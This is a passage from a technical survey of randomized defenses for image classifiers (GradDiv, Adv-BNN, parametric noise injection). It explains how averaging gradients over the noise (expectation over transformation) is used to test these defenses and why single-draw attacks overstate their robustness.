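|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with 100 random restarts | 73.2% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 56.4% | 28.2% |
| Square attack | 51.7% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 44.3% | 36.9% |

At radius 8, the Square attack, a black-box method, lowered accuracy by 22 points more than PGD did. Athalye and colleagues list this as a symptom of misleading gradients. Eustratiadis and colleagues checked their network against that list and concluded that it didn't show this symptom, but the black-box attacks they used alter only one to five pixels and were weaker than PGD. The PGD row is also hard to believe on its own, because its 56.4% accuracy at radius 32 is higher than the average RobustBench model's accuracy at radius 8.

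The 49.0% could understate robustness, while the 71.2% probably overstates it. The Square results hardly change between radius 1 and radius 16, which would be odd if larger changes to the input were causing the errors. An attack that queries a noisy network thousands of times will sometimes hit a noise sample that causes an error, and if it counts that as a success, it will appear to fool the network at any radius.

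*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) also ties the shape of the noise to the attack. It measures how a network's activations change between clean and modified pictures, then injects noise whose covariance follows those changes. This noise improved robustness more than unstructured noise did across a wide range of attacks and natural changes to pictures, though the size of the advantage depended on the noise strength and the layer. Noise based on a covariance measured on attacked pictures also worked well against other modifications. The Square attack again behaved differently from the white-box attacks, and the experiments don't show whether other black-box attacks would do the same.

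### Gradient diversity

Keeping the noise large doesn't guarantee that it hinders an attacker. If every draw of the network has nearly the same loss gradient, the attacker can use the gradient from any one draw. *GradDiv* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2021) therefore penalizes alignment between the gradients. The penalty works with any network whose randomness is trainable, and the paper mainly adds it to the adversarial training of the Bayesian network Adv-BNN.

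For a small step of size β in direction g, the expected loss rises by about

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[L(x+\beta g) - L(x)\big] \approx \beta\,\hat g^{\top} g, \qquad \hat g = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_x L\big]$$

The best direction is therefore the average gradient ĝ, which the averaged-gradient attack estimates. Lee and colleagues show that the rise is at most a constant times the mean resultant length ρ. To get ρ, scale every draw's gradient to length 1 and measure the length of their average. If all gradients point the same way, ρ is 1. Two gradients at right angles give 0.71, and two opposite ones give 0. They try three penalties that lower ρ, and the one they chose for CIFAR-10 is

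$$R = -\log\det\big(G^{\top}G\big)$$

where the columns of G are the unit gradients from three draws. The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the gradients span. It equals 1 when they are all at right angles, which makes R zero, and it falls to 0 as they line up, which makes R infinite.

Without the penalty, the gradients of Adv-BNN tended to become more aligned during training, much as the noise in PNI tended to shrink. With the penalty, ρ on one MNIST test image fell from 0.64 to 0.15. Adversarial examples also transferred less well between draws. When Lee and colleagues made them against one draw on MNIST and tested them on another, accuracy averaged 75%, compared with 24% for plain Adv-BNN.

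VGG-16 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 and tested with a large set of attacks. The attacks used one fixed noise draw, a new draw at each step, or the average of 10 draws at each step. The last row gives the share of images classified correctly under every attack.

| Attack | Adversarial training | RSE | Adv-BNN | Adv-BNN with GradDiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.83% | 84.27% | 75.78% | 77.51% |
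| PGD, new draw each step | – | 22.74% | 50.31% | 59.24% |
| PGD, average of 10 draws | – | 39.66% | 43.39% | 45.88% |
| Auto-PGD, average of 10 draws | – | 28.40% | 59.74% | 68.91% |
| All attacks combined | 35.44% | 19.34% | 42.95% | 45.77% |

RSE, whose noise level is set by hand, scores well below plain adversarial training here. GradDiv adds 2.8 points to Adv-BNN, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The gain was 8.9 points under PGD with one new draw per step and 2.5 points when the attack averaged ten draws, so most of the advantage disappeared as the attacker's gradient estimate improved.

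The long list of attacks adds little assurance because, for both Bayesian networks, the combined score is almost exactly the score under PGD with ten draws. Auto-PGD is normally the stronger attack, but it left accuracy 16 to 23 points higher. It adjusts its step size by checking whether the loss has gone up, and noise probably makes that check unreliable.

Here is how the four designs compare, with each group's own headline result on CIFAR-10.

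| Design | Where the randomness enters | What keeps it from vanishing | Adversarial training | Headline result and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | Input of every convolution layer | Fixed by hand | No | 86.06% under C&W at c = 0.03, adapted to the noise |
| Learn2Perturb | Feature maps, one strength per element | Reward for larger θ, and a floor | Yes | 56.06% under 7-step PGD, one draw; 53.34% with 80 draws |
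| WCA-Net | Features before the last layer, correlated | Logarithm of the noise along the class weights | No | 71.4% under 10-step PGD, 50 draws; 49.0% under Square |
| GradDiv | Weights (through Adv-BNN) | Penalty on aligned gradients, on top of Adv-BNN's own loss | Yes | 45.77% under all attacks combined, up to 10 draws |

### How many draws are enough

GradDiv could raise measured robustness in two ways. If the average gradient is actually small, the expected loss is nearly flat around the image, and a small change to the image does little harm whatever the attacker knows. Scattered gradients also make the average harder to estimate, but an attacker can overcome that by drawing more samples. Lee and colleagues describe their aim as "to confuse the adversary about the true gradient", which fits the second explanation better than the first.

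A rough calculation shows how much the estimate suffers. If the attacker averages n unit gradients, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true average is about

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2)/n}}$$

With 20 draws this is 0.97 at ρ = 0.64, the value for plain Adv-BNN on that MNIST picture. At ρ = 0.15, the value with GradDiv, it is 0.56, and the attacker would need about 185 draws to reach 0.9. The 20-draw attack is therefore much weaker against the network with GradDiv. However, PGD does some extra averaging because it takes many steps with fresh draws at each. Lee and colleagues report that raising n above 20 made no significant difference on MNIST and STL-10, another picture set. They used only 10 draws for the CIFAR-10 results.

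In tests of *DRIFT* (2025), a random defense whose name stands for "divergent response in filtered transformations", increasing the number of draws per PGD step from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy at every radius, by 5.8 points at 1/255 and by about 19 points at radii from 4/255 to 8/255. Going from 10 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by 6.3 points at 8/255, so it was still falling at the largest number of draws tested.

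## Learning a distribution over weights: Adv-BNN

The noise layers described so far add noise to an ordinary network and then need an extra device to stop training from removing it. A Bayesian neural network instead treats its weights as unknown quantities that the training data only partly determine, so training produces a range of plausible values for each weight. The training objective already contains a term that keeps this range from collapsing. Adv-BNN combines such a network with adversarial training. Xuanqing Liu, who had also led the work on RSE, and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2019 and reported 10 to 16 points more robust accuracy than adversarial training alone.

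### Prior and posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. In Adv-BNN the prior for every weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀, so small weights are more plausible than large ones. The training data D then count for or against each setting of the weights w. The measure is the likelihood p(D | w), the probability that a network with those weights gives to the correct labels. Bayes' rule combines the two:

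$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, which is high for weights that fit the data and were not implausible under the prior. Suppose σ₀ is 0.15 and the data alone would give an estimate of 0.12 for one weight, with standard deviation 0.05. The posterior for that weight is a Gaussian with mean 0.108 and standard deviation 0.047. The prior has moved the estimate slightly towards zero, and the data have reduced the standard deviation to about a third of its prior value.

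To classify a picture, a Bayesian neural network averages the predictions from all possible weight settings, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) point out in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that this amounts to using an ensemble of infinitely many networks.

Nobody can compute the denominator p(D) for a real network, because it is an integral over every possible setting of what may be millions of weights. Researchers can still draw samples from the posterior without calculating it, for instance by adding Gaussian noise to ordinary training steps. Liu and colleagues decided against this because each training step yields only one set of weights, and successive sets become more alike as the steps get smaller.

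Liu and colleagues used variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to be as close to the posterior as possible. Their q gives each weight an independent Gaussian with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, so drawing a new network from q takes very little computation. However, the values inside one convolution filter tend to be strongly correlated, and q cannot represent that. They acknowledge this mismatch and accept it for speed and simplicity.

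### The evidence lower bound

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over draws from q, of the logarithm of q(w) divided by the target distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Putting Bayes' rule into the definition gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \log p(D) - \Big[\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\log p(D \mid w) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big)\Big]$$

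The term log p(D), called the evidence, does not depend on q, so increasing the bracketed term on the right brings q closer to the posterior. The bracketed term contains only the likelihood and the prior, both of which a computer can evaluate. It is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because a KL divergence is never negative and the term therefore never exceeds the evidence.

The first term in the bracket is the usual classification loss with its sign reversed, averaged over draws of the weights. The second term penalizes moving q away from the prior.

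### Replacing each picture by its worst case

Liu and colleagues changed the first term. For each training picture x_i with label y_i, they put in the picture within the radius that gets the lowest expected log-probability for the true class:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mu,\sigma) = \sum_i \min_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i', w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big)$$

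The minimum sits outside the expectation because the attacker must choose one picture before the network draws its weights.

The minimum is taken over a set that includes the unaltered picture, so the new first term can't be larger than the old one. The new objective is therefore still a lower bound on the evidence, but a looser one, and Liu and colleagues offer this as its Bayesian interpretation. The interpretation is weak, since *Attacking Bayes* (2024) notes that the optimum on altered data no longer approximates the original model's posterior. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, have since built a formal model in which labels arise from attacked inputs.

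### One training step

Adv-BNN stores two numbers per weight, the mean μ and s = log σ, where σ is the standard deviation. Training s instead of σ ensures that σ is positive. Training on each batch of images has four stages.

1. It attacks the batch with 10 steps of PGD. Every step draws a fresh set of weights and follows the gradient from that draw alone.
2. It holds the altered pictures fixed and draws one more set of weights, w = μ + σε, where each ε is a standard Gaussian number. The whole batch shares this draw.
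3. It runs the network on the altered pictures, computes the classification loss and adds the KL penalty, scaled by λ/N. Here N is the number of training pictures and λ is the KL weight.
4. It computes the gradients for μ and s and updates both.

Writing the weight as μ + σε is what makes the last stage possible. The randomness sits entirely in ε, which does not depend on the parameters, so ordinary backpropagation applies. Blundell and colleagues call this method Bayes by Backprop and prove that the resulting gradients are correct on average. If g is the gradient of the classification loss for the weight that was drawn, the two gradients are

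$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu} = g + \frac{\lambda}{N}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma_0^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial s} = g\,\sigma\,\varepsilon_w + \frac{\lambda}{N}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1\Big)$$

where ε_w is the draw for this weight, with a subscript to keep it apart from the attack radius.

For a weight with μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, a draw of −1.2 gives the network a weight of 0.04. If g is 0.3, the data contribute 0.3 to the gradient for μ and 0.3 × 0.05 × (−1.2) = −0.018 to the gradient for s. The gradient for s is negative because the noise moved the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so the update widens the distribution. With the settings that Liu and colleagues used on the image dataset STL-10 (N = 5,000, λ = 1/50, σ₀ = 0.15), the penalty adds only 0.000018 to the gradient for μ and −0.0000036 to the gradient for s.

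The penalty affects s even though it looks negligible beside the data term. The data term's gradient for s changes sign from draw to draw and mostly cancels, while the penalty pushes s in the same direction at every step.

### The penalty in numbers

For two Gaussians the KL divergence has an exact formula. For one weight it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12$$

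With μ = 0.1, σ = 0.05 and σ₀ = 0.15, the logarithm is log 3 = 1.099 and the fraction is 0.0125/0.045 = 0.278, so the penalty is about 0.88 after subtracting 1/2. Reducing σ to 0.005 raises the logarithm to log 30 = 3.401 and lowers the fraction slightly to 0.223, so the penalty rises to about 3.12. The penalty grows without limit as σ approaches zero and the noise vanishes.

Too much noise also increases the penalty. At σ = 0.45, three times the prior's standard deviation, it is again about 3.12. The logarithm discourages too little noise, much as the logarithm in WCA-Net's loss does, and the σ² term discourages too much. The μ² term depends only on the mean. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes it as a form of weight decay whose strength is set by the standard deviations.

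The formula also shows where the noise settles. Averaged over draws, the data push σ down with a force of about hσ², where h is the curvature of the average loss along that weight, the same quantity that drives PNI's coefficients towards zero. Setting this against the penalty's push gives

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\dfrac{N h}{\lambda} + \dfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2}}$$

A weight that doesn't affect the loss (h = 0) keeps the prior's full standard deviation, while one that affects it strongly gets a small but nonzero standard deviation. Adv-BNN can therefore adjust the noise on each weight to what the network tolerates. Two hyperparameters set by hand, λ and σ₀, still control the overall amount of noise.

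### The KL weight

In the plain ELBO, λ is 1. Liu and colleagues found that this can regularize too heavily when the data set is small or the network large, and they allowed any λ between 0 and 1. (Their paper writes α for it, which has nothing to do with PNI's α.)

Suppose a network has 10 million weights, each with a penalty of 0.88. The total penalty is 8.8 million, or about 175 for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a classification loss of only 2.3 per image. Training can therefore reduce the total loss far more by moving weights back to the prior, where the penalty is zero, than by classifying images correctly.

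Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked this out exactly for a linear network with one hidden layer of M units. At λ = 1 and beyond a certain width, the best q gives every weight a mean of exactly zero, so the trained network ignores the data. If λ instead shrinks as the width grows, the average prediction starts to reflect the data once λ falls as fast as 1/√M with a small enough constant. But the spread of the predictions stays at its prior value unless λ falls as fast as 1/M, and it vanishes if λ falls faster than 1/M. No such schedule recovers both the average and the spread of the exact posterior. Their networks are much simpler than the ones in Adv-BNN and were not adversarially trained, so the rates may not carry over. Still, the result makes it doubtful that a λ chosen for good accuracy also gives the right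 amount of randomness.

Lowering λ has the same effect as repeating every training picture 1/λ times, because dividing the whole objective by λ gives the KL term a weight of 1 and multiplies the data term by 1/λ. With λ = 1/50, the 5,000 training pictures of STL-10 count as 250,000. This shrinks the noise: for a weight with h = 0.01 and σ₀ = 0.15, the formula above gives a standard deviation of 0.103 at λ = 1 and 0.020 at λ = 1/50.

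The practice was common well before and after Adv-BNN. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, list variational methods that use λ from 1/2 down to 0.00001. They regard this as a symptom of a problem with the prior, the likelihood or the inference, since a sound Bayesian model shouldn't need to overcount its data. In their experiments with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which sampled the posterior instead of using variational inference, sharpening the posterior in a similar way clearly improved accuracy.

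*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) distinguishes using a small λ, which strengthens only the likelihood, from the "cold" posterior of Wenzel and colleagues, which also sharpens the prior. With Gaussian priors, the two differ only by a rescaling of the prior's variance. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) disputes that the sharpening is necessary and attributes most of the benefit of sharpening to data augmentation, the use of slightly altered copies of training pictures.

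Liu and colleagues used λ = 1 and a narrow prior (σ₀ = 0.05) on CIFAR-10, and λ = 1/50 with σ₀ = 0.15 on their other two image datasets. They report that they did not tune these values heavily and that results were not sensitive to σ₀. This insensitivity fits the formula, since Nh/λ is far larger than 1/σ₀² for any weight that matters much to the loss, so the prior's width hardly affects the outcome.

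### PNI as the same model without a prior

Parametric noise injection on weights also defines a Gaussian distribution for every weight. With σ_layer for the spread of a layer's weights, the weight that the network actually uses follows

$$\tilde w_i \sim \mathcal{N}\big(w_i,\; \alpha^2\sigma_{\text{layer}}^2\big)$$

The trained weight w_i corresponds to μ, and ασ_layer corresponds to σ. Both methods draw new weights on every pass and train on single-draw PGD. They differ in how freely the standard deviations can vary and in what keeps them from shrinking to zero.

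PNI's default version has one noise coefficient per layer, so unlike Adv-BNN, it cannot reduce the noise on a sensitive weight without reducing it across the whole layer. The PNI variant with one coefficient per weight removes this difference.

PNI has no prior and so no KL penalty, which corresponds to λ = 0. The formula for σ² then gives zero for any weight with positive curvature. This agrees with the twenty coefficients that Rakin and colleagues saw fall below 0.01 in ordinary training. Weight decay gives PNI a counterpart to the KL penalty's μ² term, but not to its logarithm term.

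PNI has no KL penalty. If each of its layers had a zero-mean prior with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights, and those weights averaged zero, the mean penalty per weight would be α²/2 − log α. This is 1.42 at PNI's starting value of α = 0.25 and 6.91 at 0.001, where the last layer ended even after adversarial training. A KL penalty would therefore have strongly discouraged the very low noise that PNI learned in some layers. That doesn't show that more noise there would have improved robustness, because the penalty favors noise regardless of its effect on robustness.

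### Why randomness might help adversarial training

Liu and colleagues also had to explain why random weights should add anything to adversarial training. Their argument starts from a first-order expansion of the loss. A change ξ to the picture raises the loss by about ξ multiplied by the gradient with respect to the pixels, and under a per-pixel limit the attacker's best choice raises it by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Adversarial training therefore behaves roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on that gradient:

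$$\min_w\; L\big(f(x;w),y\big) + \varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x L\big(f(x;w),y\big)\big\|_1$$

This keeps the gradient small around the training images, but two of the same researchers had found earlier that on CIFAR-10 it stays large around test images. They hoped random weights would close this gap, because their analysis of RSE had loosely connected noise to a similar penalty.

### The reported results

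Liu and colleagues compared Adv-BNN with adversarial training on the same architectures. They used a VGG network for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet-143, a subset of ImageNet with 143 classes and 18,073 training images of 64 by 64 pixels. They used a smaller network for STL-10, whose images are 96 by 96 pixels. The perturbation radius in training was 8/256 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet-143. The test attack was PGD with 20 steps and one new sample of the weights per step.

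| Picture set | Radius | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.3% | 79.7% | −0.6 |
| | 0.015 | 58.3% | 68.7% | +10.4 |
| | 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% | +14.3 |
| | 0.07 | 10.3% | 18.6% | +8.3 |
| STL-10 | 0 | 63.2% | 59.9% | −3.3 |
| | 0.015 | 46.7% | 51.8% | +5.1 |
| | 0.035 | 27.4% | 37.6% | +10.2 |
| | 0.07 | 7.0% | 21.1% | +14.1 |
| ImageNet-143 | 0 | 48.7% | 47.3% | −1.4 |
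| | 0.004 | 37.6% | 43.8% | +6.2 |
| | 0.01 | 23.0% | 39.3% | +16.3 |
| | 0.02 | 7.5% | 24.6% | +17.1 |

Adv-BNN was slightly less accurate on clean images but much more accurate under attack. Liu and colleagues note that a smaller λ would recover the clean accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 baseline of 31.1% is below the 45% to 50% that other networks reach with adversarial training, but it was measured at a radius slightly larger than 8/255 and on a weaker architecture. Linear interpolation between the reported points gives about 36% at 8/255 for adversarial training and just under 50% for Adv-BNN. These are close to the 35.4% and 50.3% that Lee and colleagues later measured on VGG-16 while testing GradDiv, although their 35.4% comes from a combination of attacks. Both the baseline and the single-draw score of Adv-BNN therefore seem reproducible.

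On STL-10, however, the lead over a better-tuned baseline disappeared when Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradients.

The ImageNet-143 results are the most striking. Under attack at the training radius, adversarial training lost more than half of its clean accuracy, while Adv-BNN lost only 8 of 47 points. With about 126 training images per class, overfitting is a serious problem, and noise in the weights might well reduce it. But accuracy would also stay high if noisy gradients had misled the attack.

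Liu and colleagues knew that noise can mislead an attacker, but they argued that it cancels out over the many steps of PGD, so the attack approximates the maximum of the expected loss without averaging within a step. To check this, they raised the number of steps from 20 to as many as 1,000, and accuracy hardly changed. This shows that the attack had stopped improving, but not whether it had come near the worst image within the radius or had only gone as far as single-draw steps could take it.

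### Bayesian weights alone, and the cost

A Bayesian network trained only on clean images was no more robust than an undefended one. The plain ELBO has no term for adversarial images, so training does not push the sampled networks to resist them, and sampling the weights at random was evidently not enough to make them robust.

A transfer experiment supports this. Liu and colleagues made adversarial images against one network and tested them on another, then divided the resulting loss of accuracy by the loss from attacking the second network directly. A ratio of 1 means that the transferred images reduce accuracy as much as the direct attack does. Between the undefended network and the plain Bayesian one, the ratio was about 0.85 in both directions, so largely the same images fool both. Among RSE, Adv-BNN and the adversarially trained network, it was about 0.5 to 0.6, so their adversarial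 examples overlap less. However, if PGD underperforms as the direct attack against a noisy network, the denominator is too small and the ratio is too high.

Storing a deviation for every weight doubles Adv-BNN's parameter count. Training takes little longer than adversarial training, because each attack step still needs only one forward and one backward pass. At prediction time, Adv-BNN averages its predictions over random draws of the weights, and on ImageNet-143 accuracy levelled off at 10 to 20 draws on both clean and attacked images. Each classification therefore takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as it does for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture.

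## The attack that averages gradients over the noise

Liu and colleagues tested Adv-BNN, and Rakin and colleagues tested PNI, with attacks that draw the noise once at each step. The averaged-gradient attack draws the noise many times at each step and follows the average of the gradients. It is usually called expectation over transformation (EoT) because its inventors first averaged over random transformations of an image. In retests, it removed much or all of the lead that PNI and Adv-BNN had over plain adversarial training.

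### From one draw to many

The attacker chooses the altered picture x′ before the network draws its noise z, so the target is the expected loss over all draws:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(f(x';w,z),y)\big]$$

PGD needs the gradient of this expectation. If the distribution of z doesn't depend on the picture, the gradient of the expectation equals the expectation of the gradient, which the attacker can estimate from n draws:

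$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_z[L] = \mathbb{E}_z[\nabla_{x'} L] \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{x'} L(f(x';w,z_i),y)$$

The estimate is correct on average for any n, including n = 1. Its standard deviation is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of a single gradient. The single-draw attack therefore has the same target as the averaged one and differs only in that its steps are noisier.

As an algorithm, with T steps of size β:

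1. Start from a random point x′ inside the radius.
2. Draw n new noise samples z₁ to zₙ.
3. Run the network on x′ with each sample and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
4. Average the n gradients.
5. Move every pixel value by β in the direction of the sign of its average gradient, and clip the result to the radius.
6. Go back to stage 2 until T steps are complete.
7. Draw a new set of noise samples, average the network's probabilities over them, and check whether the top class is still the true one.

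The noise in stage 2 has to be new each time. One defense that Athalye and colleagues broke randomly resized and padded the picture before classifying it. Its designers had attacked it with a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the fixed patterns. When they drew new patterns each time, accuracy fell to 0%. Stage 7 also needs new noise, because the attack has fitted the picture to the samples it used.

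### Why one draw misleads

Take one pixel value whose gradient averages 0.1 over the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between draws. The attacker should raise it. PGD only uses the sign of the gradient, so all that matters is how often the estimate comes out positive. If the noise is roughly Gaussian, that probability is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1\,\sqrt n}{0.5}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. One draw gives Φ(0.2), or 58%, which is little better than a coin toss. With 25 draws the sign is right 84% of the time, and with 100 draws 98%.

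A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values. If all of them behaved like this one, a single-draw step would move about 1,780 in the right direction and about 1,290 in the wrong one. The wrong moves would cancel most of the right ones, so the loss would rise by only 16% as much as with a perfect step. With 25 draws it would rise by 68% as much, and with 100 draws by 95%.

The number of draws needed grows with the square of the noise. This pixel needs about 68 draws for the sign of its averaged gradient to be right 95% of the time. If its mean gradient were half as large, it would need about 270.

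### Does the noise cancel over many steps?

Liu and colleagues used the law of large numbers to argue that the noise cancels over many steps, and described their attack as the method that Athalye and colleagues suggested. But Athalye and colleagues summed ten gradients within every step when they attacked stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly drops activations. Their statement that inaccurate gradients average out over many steps was about a different attack, which replaces an operation that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation.

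The argument can still be tested on the pixel above. If its mean gradient stays at 0.1 throughout the attack, each step moves the pixel up by β with probability p and down by β with probability 1 − p. Clipping holds the pixel in place if a move would take it past the radius. This is a bounded random walk, and in the long run each position is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the one just below it.

With one draw, p/(1 − p) is 1.38. If the attack takes steps of ε/4, the size Mądry and colleagues used in training, the pixel has nine possible positions from −ε to ε. It is at ε, where the attacker wants it, only 29% of the time, and its average position is 0.47ε. With 25 draws, the ratio is 5.3 and the average position is 0.94ε. The table gives the same calculation for other settings.

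| Draws per step | Sign is right | Long-run average, step ε/4 | Long-run average, step ε/20 | After 20 steps of ε/20 from the original picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.47ε | 0.87ε | 0.16ε |
| 10 | 74% | 0.86ε | 0.97ε | 0.47ε |
| 25 | 84% | 0.94ε | 0.99ε | 0.68ε |
| 100 | 98% | 0.99ε | 1.00ε | 0.95ε |

Taking more steps of the same size does not change the long-run averages. With steps of ε/4, the pixel can cross its whole range in eight steps, so its position depends mostly on the last few draws. The law of large numbers applies to averages over a growing number of draws, but clipping removes the influence of the earlier ones. An attack of this kind would score about the same with 100 steps as with 1,000, while getting less than half of the available gain from the pixel. The flat accuracy that Liu and colleagues measured between 20 and 1,000 steps is therefore not evidence that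 the noise had cancelled, unless they also made the steps smaller. Zimmermann also found no gain beyond 150 steps.

Their argument is right for small steps. With a step of ε/20, one draw per step gets the pixel to 0.87ε on average, because its position now depends on more draws. But this takes well over 100 steps, and after 20 steps the pixel has reached only 0.16ε. Small steps with one draw and large steps with many draws are two ways of averaging over the same number of gradients. The appendix to the Adv-BNN paper writes the attack as gradient ascent with a separate step size for each step, and the noise would average out if those sizes shrank over time. But the PGD formula in the paper's main text has a fixed step size and uses only the gradient's sign.

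This is an idealisation. Real gradients change as the attack alters the picture, which is why PGD takes many steps. The ratio of 0.1 to 0.5 is only an example, and real ratios vary between pixels. A single draw gets the signs right more often for pixels with large mean gradients, which matter most to the loss, so a single-draw attack on a real network probably loses less than the table suggests.

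Some noisy networks have gradients that hardly need averaging. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a defense with random features on which the averaged attack was no stronger than ordinary PGD. Consistent with this, the network held up against 1,000 steps and 10 restarts, and the Square attack was weaker than PGD. The random-walk model allows for such cases, since one draw gets the sign of a pixel's gradient right 98% of the time if the mean gradient is twice as large as its noise. Whether averaging matters depends on the trained network, so a tester has to measure it.

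### The average loss or the loss of the averaged prediction

Stage 4 of the algorithm averages the gradients of the loss. But a network that averages its outputs over several draws predicts from the average probability, and the loss of that average is a different quantity. With p_i for the probability of the true class in draw i, the two are

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac1n\sum_i -\log p_i, \qquad L_{\text{pred}} = -\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i p_i\Big)$$

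Their gradients combine the draws with different weights:

$$\nabla L_{\text{avg}} = -\frac1n\sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}\nabla p_i, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{pred}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_j p_j}\sum_i \nabla p_i$$

Suppose the true class has probability 0.9 in one draw and 0.01 in another. The gradient of the average loss weights the two probability gradients by 1.1 and 100. About 99% of the weight therefore goes to the draw that already misclassifies the picture, although the attacker still has to fool the other one. The loss of the averaged prediction weights both gradients equally.

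This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because a probability near 0 barely responds to changes in the picture. The gap between the scores of the two leading classes responds more evenly, so it is a fairer measure. By that measure, for a network with two classes, the average loss puts 91% of its weight on the draw where the attack has already fooled the network, and the loss of the averaged prediction puts 90% on the other draw.

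The choice affects which changes the attack makes to the picture. One change might lower the 0.01 to 0.001, which raises the average loss by 1.15 but lowers the average probability only from 0.455 to 0.4505, too little to matter. Another might lower the 0.9 to 0.5, which raises the average loss by only 0.29 but lowers the average probability to 0.255 and could well flip the prediction. An attacker who follows the average loss would choose the first change.

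*Attacking Bayes* recommends attacking the loss of the averaged prediction for this kind of network. It calls the averaged loss gradient a weaker attack whenever the loss is convex, as the usual classification loss is. With a convex loss, the average loss is at least as high as the loss of the averaged prediction and can be much higher. In the example, the average loss is 2.36, which would correspond to a probability of 0.095 for the true class, but the average probability is 0.455. A single badly wrong draw can therefore make an attack look successful while the averaged prediction stays correct.

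The better attack is no harder to run. Dividing by the sum of the probabilities doesn't change any signs, so for PGD the gradient of L_pred amounts to the plain average of the gradients of p_i. This is also close to the original method of Athalye and colleagues, who differentiated the classifier's expected output. Zimmermann and Popovic and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of the loss when they retested Adv-BNN and PNI, so their results may still overstate the robustness of those networks. The two methods are equivalent with a single draw, and the difference is probably small for most pictures. If the draws agree, all the p_i are nearly equal and the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. They differ more when the noise is strong enough for some draws to be right and others wrong.

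### Choosing the number of draws

Ten draws per step has been a common choice. Athalye and colleagues found that ten gave useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning, and their attack reduced its accuracy to 0% at radius 0.031. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), which proposes a defense that sends each input along a randomly chosen path through the network, reports no significant gain from using more than ten. *Attacking Bayes* also used ten and found no need for more. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which covers adversarial examples made on one network and tested on others, increasing the draws from one to five made the attack much stronger, and increasing them to ten added little.

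These results don't carry over to PNI or Adv-BNN. The Bayesian networks in *Attacking Bayes* had no adversarial training, and ordinary PGD breaks such networks easily. Adversarial training shrinks the gradient with respect to the pixels, so the same amount of noise may hide more of it and force the attacker to use more draws. In the tests of *DRIFT*, accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, and the last doubling of draws lowered it by only 1.1 points at radius 1/255 but by 6.3 points at 8/255. So a number of draws that is enough at a small radius may be too low at a larger one.

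Other testers have averaged over more draws. Popovic and colleagues used 25 against PNI. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) used 40 against a defense that drops random pixels and then reconstructs the image, after finding that the defense's designers had not dealt properly with its randomness. Jeddi and colleagues used 80 and concluded that neither Learn2Perturb nor the rival methods they tested had obfuscated gradients, but the retests of PNI contradict this.

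In practice a tester doubles the number of draws until accuracy stops falling. One doubling may not be enough. In the pixel example, a step achieves 47% of the possible gain with 10 draws, 63% with 20, 79% with 40 and 93% with 80. Chance also affects the comparison. At 50% accuracy on 1,000 test pictures the standard error is 1.6 points, so a drop of one point could easily be chance. On 10,000 pictures it is 0.5 points. *DRIFT* reduced this problem by using the same random numbers in the runs it compared.

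### Errors in attack code

Some attacks fail because of bugs, and *Attacking Bayes* describes several such bugs in the published code of Bayesian defenses. In one case, accuracy under PGD on MNIST fell from above 90% to below 3% after the bugs were fixed.

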